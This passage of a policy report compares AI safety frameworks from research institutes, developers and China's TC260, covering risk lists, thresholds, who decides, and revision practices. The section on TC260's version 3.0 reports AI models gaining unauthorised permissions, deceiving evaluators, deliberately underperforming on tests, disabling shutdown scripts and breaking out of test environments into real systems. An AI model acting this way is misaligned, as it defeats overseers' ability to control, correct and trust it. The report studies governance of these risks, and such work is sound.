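The Future of Life Institute grades whole companies, of which the policy is one part. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), its staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, using company documents, research papers, benchmark results and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts then graded each company in six domains, choosing their own weights, and the institute averaged their grades. These are the results for the five companies that SaferAI also covered:

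| Company | SaferAI's score for the policy (%) | Safety Index grade for the policy | Safety Index grade overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34 | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33 | C+ | C |
| Meta | 21 | C- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20 | C | C |
| xAI | 16 | D | F |

The Safety Index grades policies on four indicators with the same names as SaferAI's four components, so the two graders probably look for similar things. This makes it less reassuring that they put the companies in nearly the same order. They differ more on what counts as good, since 34 percent would not normally translate to a B-.

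They rank Meta and Google DeepMind in different orders. Stelling and colleagues credit Meta with firmer commitments on risk modelling and monitoring, and criticise Google DeepMind's policy for phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". However, the two companies' unrounded scores differ by less than one point, and all of that difference comes from governance.

Like SaferAI, the Future of Life Institute depends heavily on what companies choose to publish. Its survey fills some gaps, but the answers are self-reported. Five of the nine companies replied (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.AI), and they ranked in the top five. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, or not answering may lower a company's score. The scoring method explains at least part of the pattern, because one of the 37 indicators is whether the company took part in the survey.

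The experts criticized promises to pause most harshly. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or withdrawn pledges to stop unilaterally when they approach a red line, and some now make stopping depend on what competitors do. One reviewer called this a "moving goalpost".

### Point by point

Both graders assess companies only, so the institute frameworks have no comparable scores. The table compares the two kinds by their main features.

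| | Institute frameworks | Developer policies |
|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Often broad; the Shanghai framework adds persuasion, self-replication and accidents | Usually two to four areas, mainly weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, including automated AI research |
| Form of thresholds | Outcomes with early warnings (Shanghai), probability and damage (SaferAI), or points on a test (Berkeley) | Mostly abilities described in words |
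| Access to models | Open weights and products on sale; internal models only with permission | Complete for the company's own models |
| Who judges | Independent researchers, or the developer that adopts the framework | Company leaders, usually with internal advice |
| What follows a crossing | A recommendation to suspend work or add safeguards | Stronger safeguards; pauses often depend on conditions |
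| How revisions appear | From METR's full comparison of texts to changes without stated reasons | From Anthropic's dated log to changes without stated reasons |

#### Which risks make the list

Stelling and colleagues found that most companies do not explain why they leave a risk out. Cohere, by contrast, says in its policy that it excludes self-replication and other risks from autonomous AI because studies of them are methodologically immature and often lack a clear account of how harm would occur. Shanghai AI Lab had much the same evidence but included self-replication, with a test it called preliminary.

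Cohere is right that the studies are immature, as the laboratory's own difficulties with that test show. But immature evidence doesn't show that a danger is small, and leaving the danger off the list removes a reason to collect better evidence. OpenAI's research categories are a sensible compromise because the company keeps studying such risks without setting a threshold it can't measure.

An institute can also add a risk to its framework with little effort, whereas a company that does so may have to test every new model for it and delay a release if the result is bad. A longer list of risks therefore doesn't necessarily mean more protection. The Shanghai framework, for example, lists accidents, but the laboratory has not tested any model for them.

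#### How one result fares under different thresholds

Suppose a trial finds that novices complete a dangerous laboratory procedure 10 percent of the time without a model and 30 percent with one, while experts succeed 60 percent of the time.

Under the Berkeley thresholds, the model passes. The gain of 20 points is below the limit of 25, and 30 percent is short of 35, the halfway point between novices and experts. (A wide margin of error could still change the result.)

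Under SaferAI's method, the result means little without an estimate of how many people would try. If the procedure were the only obstacle and ten people a year attempted it, the model would add two successful attacks a year, but if only one person a century attempted it, the model would add one every 500 years.

A model meets Anthropic's lower biology threshold if it can "significantly" help people with a basic technical background. Tripling their success rate probably qualifies, and the company can treat a model as over the threshold without proof. The vaguest wording therefore leads to the most cautious decision here, but only if a cautious person applies it. A company under pressure to release a model could decide that the same help is not significant, and outsiders would have no numerical threshold with which to challenge that decision.

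#### Who decides, and what they have at stake

The Future of Life Institute says OpenAI should end its leaders' power to override the company's internal safety advisory group. It also finds it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could stop a deployment without the executives' agreement. At both companies, the people who decide whether a model is safe enough are also responsible for its commercial success.

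Institutes have no product to sell, but they do have interests of their own. Concordia AI has taken consulting fees from companies, METR needs companies' permission to see internal models, and SaferAI has graded a policy it helped to write. These interests are smaller than a developer's stake in a release, and Concordia AI and SaferAI disclosed theirs.

#### How each kind explains its revisions

Stelling and colleagues criticise the lack of change logs because outsiders can't easily tell a sensible update from a weakened promise without a record of what changed and why. Their clearest example is xAI, whose draft policy contained specific capability thresholds that were missing from the final version of August 2025. Grok 4, released the month before, had exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks. A log with reasons would have forced xAI to explain the removal, which wasn't necessarily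 a response to Grok 4.

Companies usually announce a new version of a framework in a blog post. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) wrote that Google DeepMind's third version expanded its risk areas and refined its assessments. The company updated the post in April 2026. An announcement framed this way is unlikely to lead with changes that weakened the framework. METR's comparison of two versions of its sample policy is more useful because readers can find deleted sentences themselves.

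Institutes are not reliably more open than developers about their decisions. Shanghai AI Lab gave no reason for leaving two areas out of its 2026 tests, while Anthropic has logged several changes that make the company look worse.

A numerical risk tolerance would make some revisions easier to judge. If a company changed its limit from 1 in 10,000 a year to 1 in 1,000, anyone could see that it was ten times looser. If the company instead changed "significantly" to "substantially", it would be unclear whether the limit had been loosened, tightened or only reworded.

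### Freedom to publish and power to stop

The main trade-off is between independence and control over releases. An institute can publish a result that a company would rather hide, but it can't stop the company from releasing the model. That decision is up to the company, which is judging its own work.

Companies sometimes use that power. OpenAI paused part of its work on Astra, and Anthropic halted the general release of new advanced models in November 2026. But each company decided when to stop and what to include. Calls by company leaders for a wider pause are even less binding. The Future of Life Institute notes that such a pause would take effect only if several companies in several countries stopped together, and that the calls leave open what would trigger it, what would end it and who would decide.

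Institutes with more access to a company also have less freedom over what they publish. SaferAI can give a company a score of 8 percent because it works from public documents and needs nothing from that company. METR has seen far more, but Anthropic could remove much of the evidence from METR's assessment of automated research.

Publishing could still work through a company's reputation. Stelling and colleagues cite research finding that companies often respond to public grades, especially when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. The Safety Index offers a rough check, and its record gives little support to the hope that public grading is enough. Of the eight companies graded in both the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions, only Meta's grade rose, while four fell and three stayed the same. However, the institute added two indicators between the editions and models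 became more dangerous, so a company could have improved its practices and still received a lower grade.

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its public release, citing national security. A government can therefore stop a model without its developer's consent. The department acted under export controls, and trade law contains no threshold for what a model can do. Institutes have worked on such thresholds for years but have no legal power to apply them.

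### Shanghai AI Laboratory as author, tester and developer

Shanghai AI Laboratory belongs on both sides of this comparison because it also trains the Intern models. It is therefore the only institute discussed here that could stop its own development if one of its models crossed one of its red lines.

The laboratory has published unflattering results about Chinese models, such as DeepSeek-R1's record in the 2025 fraud simulation. This is good evidence that a state-backed institute can criticise a prominent national company.

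The laboratory has been less open about its own models. No Intern model was among the 18 it tested in 2025, and none appears in its 2026 results for hacking or persuasion. One possible reason is that Intern models were less capable than the leading models and so seemed less urgent to test. But weak models can still be dishonest or answer dangerous questions, and the laboratory tested several small models from Alibaba and Meta.

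The laboratory is free to test models and has a developer's power over its own, but the published record does not show it using the two together. Testing its own models would not fully solve the problem, because the laboratory would still be judging itself. An evaluator with no part in the framework could run the same tests on an Intern model and publish the results without the laboratory's approval. This would be inexpensive and would show whether the framework constrains the organisation that wrote it.

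According to AI Safety in China, the laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, also chairs a Chinese AI standards group, apparently under the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260. The group's vice-chairs include officials from a police research institute and the national cyber emergency response centre. At its first meeting, Zhou called for anticipating frontier risks and for countries to explore recognising one another's evaluation results.

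### China's AI Safety Governance Framework

Without a law that adopts them directly, an institute's ideas would most plausibly gain force through standards. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* classes the Shanghai and SaferAI frameworks as independent proposals, separate from official efforts in China, Europe and the United States. It warns that uncoordinated work of this kind can leave developers unsure which rules apply where.

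TC260 has published a version of its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, reports in *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) that the framework is meant to put China's Global AI Governance Initiative into practice and build consensus among governments, companies and researchers. Lin (2025) reports in *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* that the government prepared version 2.0 with professional institutions, research organisations and leading companies. TC260 developed version 3.0 in the same way.

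| Version | Released | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 9 September 2024 | Risks inherent in AI and risks from its use |
| 2.0 | 15 September 2025 | Wider effects, such as those on jobs and ethics; principles for grading risks and for trustworthy AI |
| 3.0 | 14 September 2026 | Separate treatment of AI agents and of embodied AI, such as robots |

The table combines Chinese law professor Wen Yuheng's account in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) with SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, which identifies the grading principles as new in the second version. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) had already noted growing concern about frontier risks, including loss of control and the abuse of open-source models.

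#### What version 3.0 says about loss of control

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) goes into some detail on dangers that the Shanghai framework also covers. It warns that models may obtain permissions and outside resources without authorisation, deceive evaluators, hide their real abilities and refuse instructions. A separate box describes models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, and others that deliberately underperformed when they recognised a test. It also mentions models that broke out of a test environment and into real systems to improve their scores. TC260 names no company, but the last description closely resembles the break-in at Hugging Face two months earlier.

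The preface adds a concern that the speed and direction of progress in self-improving AI could go beyond what people can predict and control. One of the five guiding principles is to keep AI under human control at all times. TC260 also wants research into shared international norms for catastrophic risks.

The shared subjects show that frontier risks have reached official guidance, but not that TC260 took the material from Shanghai AI Lab. Although version 2.0 of the Shanghai framework came out two months before TC260's third version, people across the field were discussing the same incidents.

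#### Grading by use

TC260 says that developers and regulators should grade a risk by three factors and match the safeguards to the grade:

- the setting in which people use the AI
- how intelligent the system is
- how widely people use it

A model that switches an electricity company's equipment on and off across a province calls for a higher grade and stronger controls than the same model answering visitors' questions at a museum. The setting serves the same function here as the deployment environment in E-T-C analysis.

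Grading by use suits accidents well, because the damage from a mistake depends on what the system controls, but it is less suited to misuse of open-weight models. If the museum's model can write exploits for control software, an attacker could download it and use it for that, even though its official use is harmless. Only the level of intelligence bears on that danger, and it would need a measurable definition to work as a capability threshold. TC260 may supply more detail, since grading AI applications was among the committee's priorities for 2026, according to AI Safety in China.

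#### Whether it has red lines

The state television interviewer used the term when speaking to Wen, saying that version 3.0 draws red lines by listing prohibited conduct in downloading and using open-source models. The Chinese text is in 华侨网's repost, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026).

Bans on misuse limit what people may do with a model, whereas the Shanghai framework's red lines apply to the model itself, so the developer has to act before anyone misuses it. The difference is large for open weights, because a ban on misuse gives the authorities grounds to punish an attacker but doesn't stop attackers in other countries from getting the weights.

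TC260's principles come closest to the Shanghai framework in their "bottom line" on safety, which calls for prompt measures against risks to the public, national security or human survival. They attach no test score or probability to this line and do not require development to stop. They are vaguer on this point than the Shanghai framework and most company policies.

#### How much force guidance can have

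Version 3.0 is not mandatory, but Wen described it in China Daily as a benchmark that regulators may use when supervising companies. Such a benchmark could carry considerable weight in China because the Cyberspace Administration, the country's internet regulator, oversees the drafting. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the regulator uses the yearly revisions to keep its influence over AI policy.

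The Safety Index gives another reason to expect an effect. Its reviewers thought the grades of Z.AI, Alibaba and DeepSeek largely reflected Chinese regulation, since none had published its own framework by June 2026. Companies that wait for official guidance are more likely to adopt a threshold from TC260 than one from a research institute.

The planned checks also address the problem of companies judging themselves. In *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), published on China National Radio's website (央广网), a researcher at an institute that helped draft the text describes a system of company self-assessment, third-party verification, and reviews and spot checks by regulators. An official at the regulator's technical centre was more cautious in the same report, saying that China still lacked routine professional testing for contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components, and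 of the strength of models' safeguards.

Binding standards have so far lagged behind the guidance. China's first national standards on AI security addressed current harms rather than frontier risks, as AI Safety in China reported when the final versions came out.

An institute that works through standards has to accept compromises, because companies help write them, and a slower pace. TC260 revises its framework once a year, while METR's eight-hour thresholds for AI agents were out of date within a year. A committee could keep numbers that will expire out of the standard by requiring testing there and letting an institute publish the current threshold separately, with its reasons.

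Such an arrangement would give an institute power over releases, so its independence would matter much more than it does now. If TC260 gave the task to Shanghai AI Laboratory, the laboratory would set limits for its competitors and for its own Intern models.
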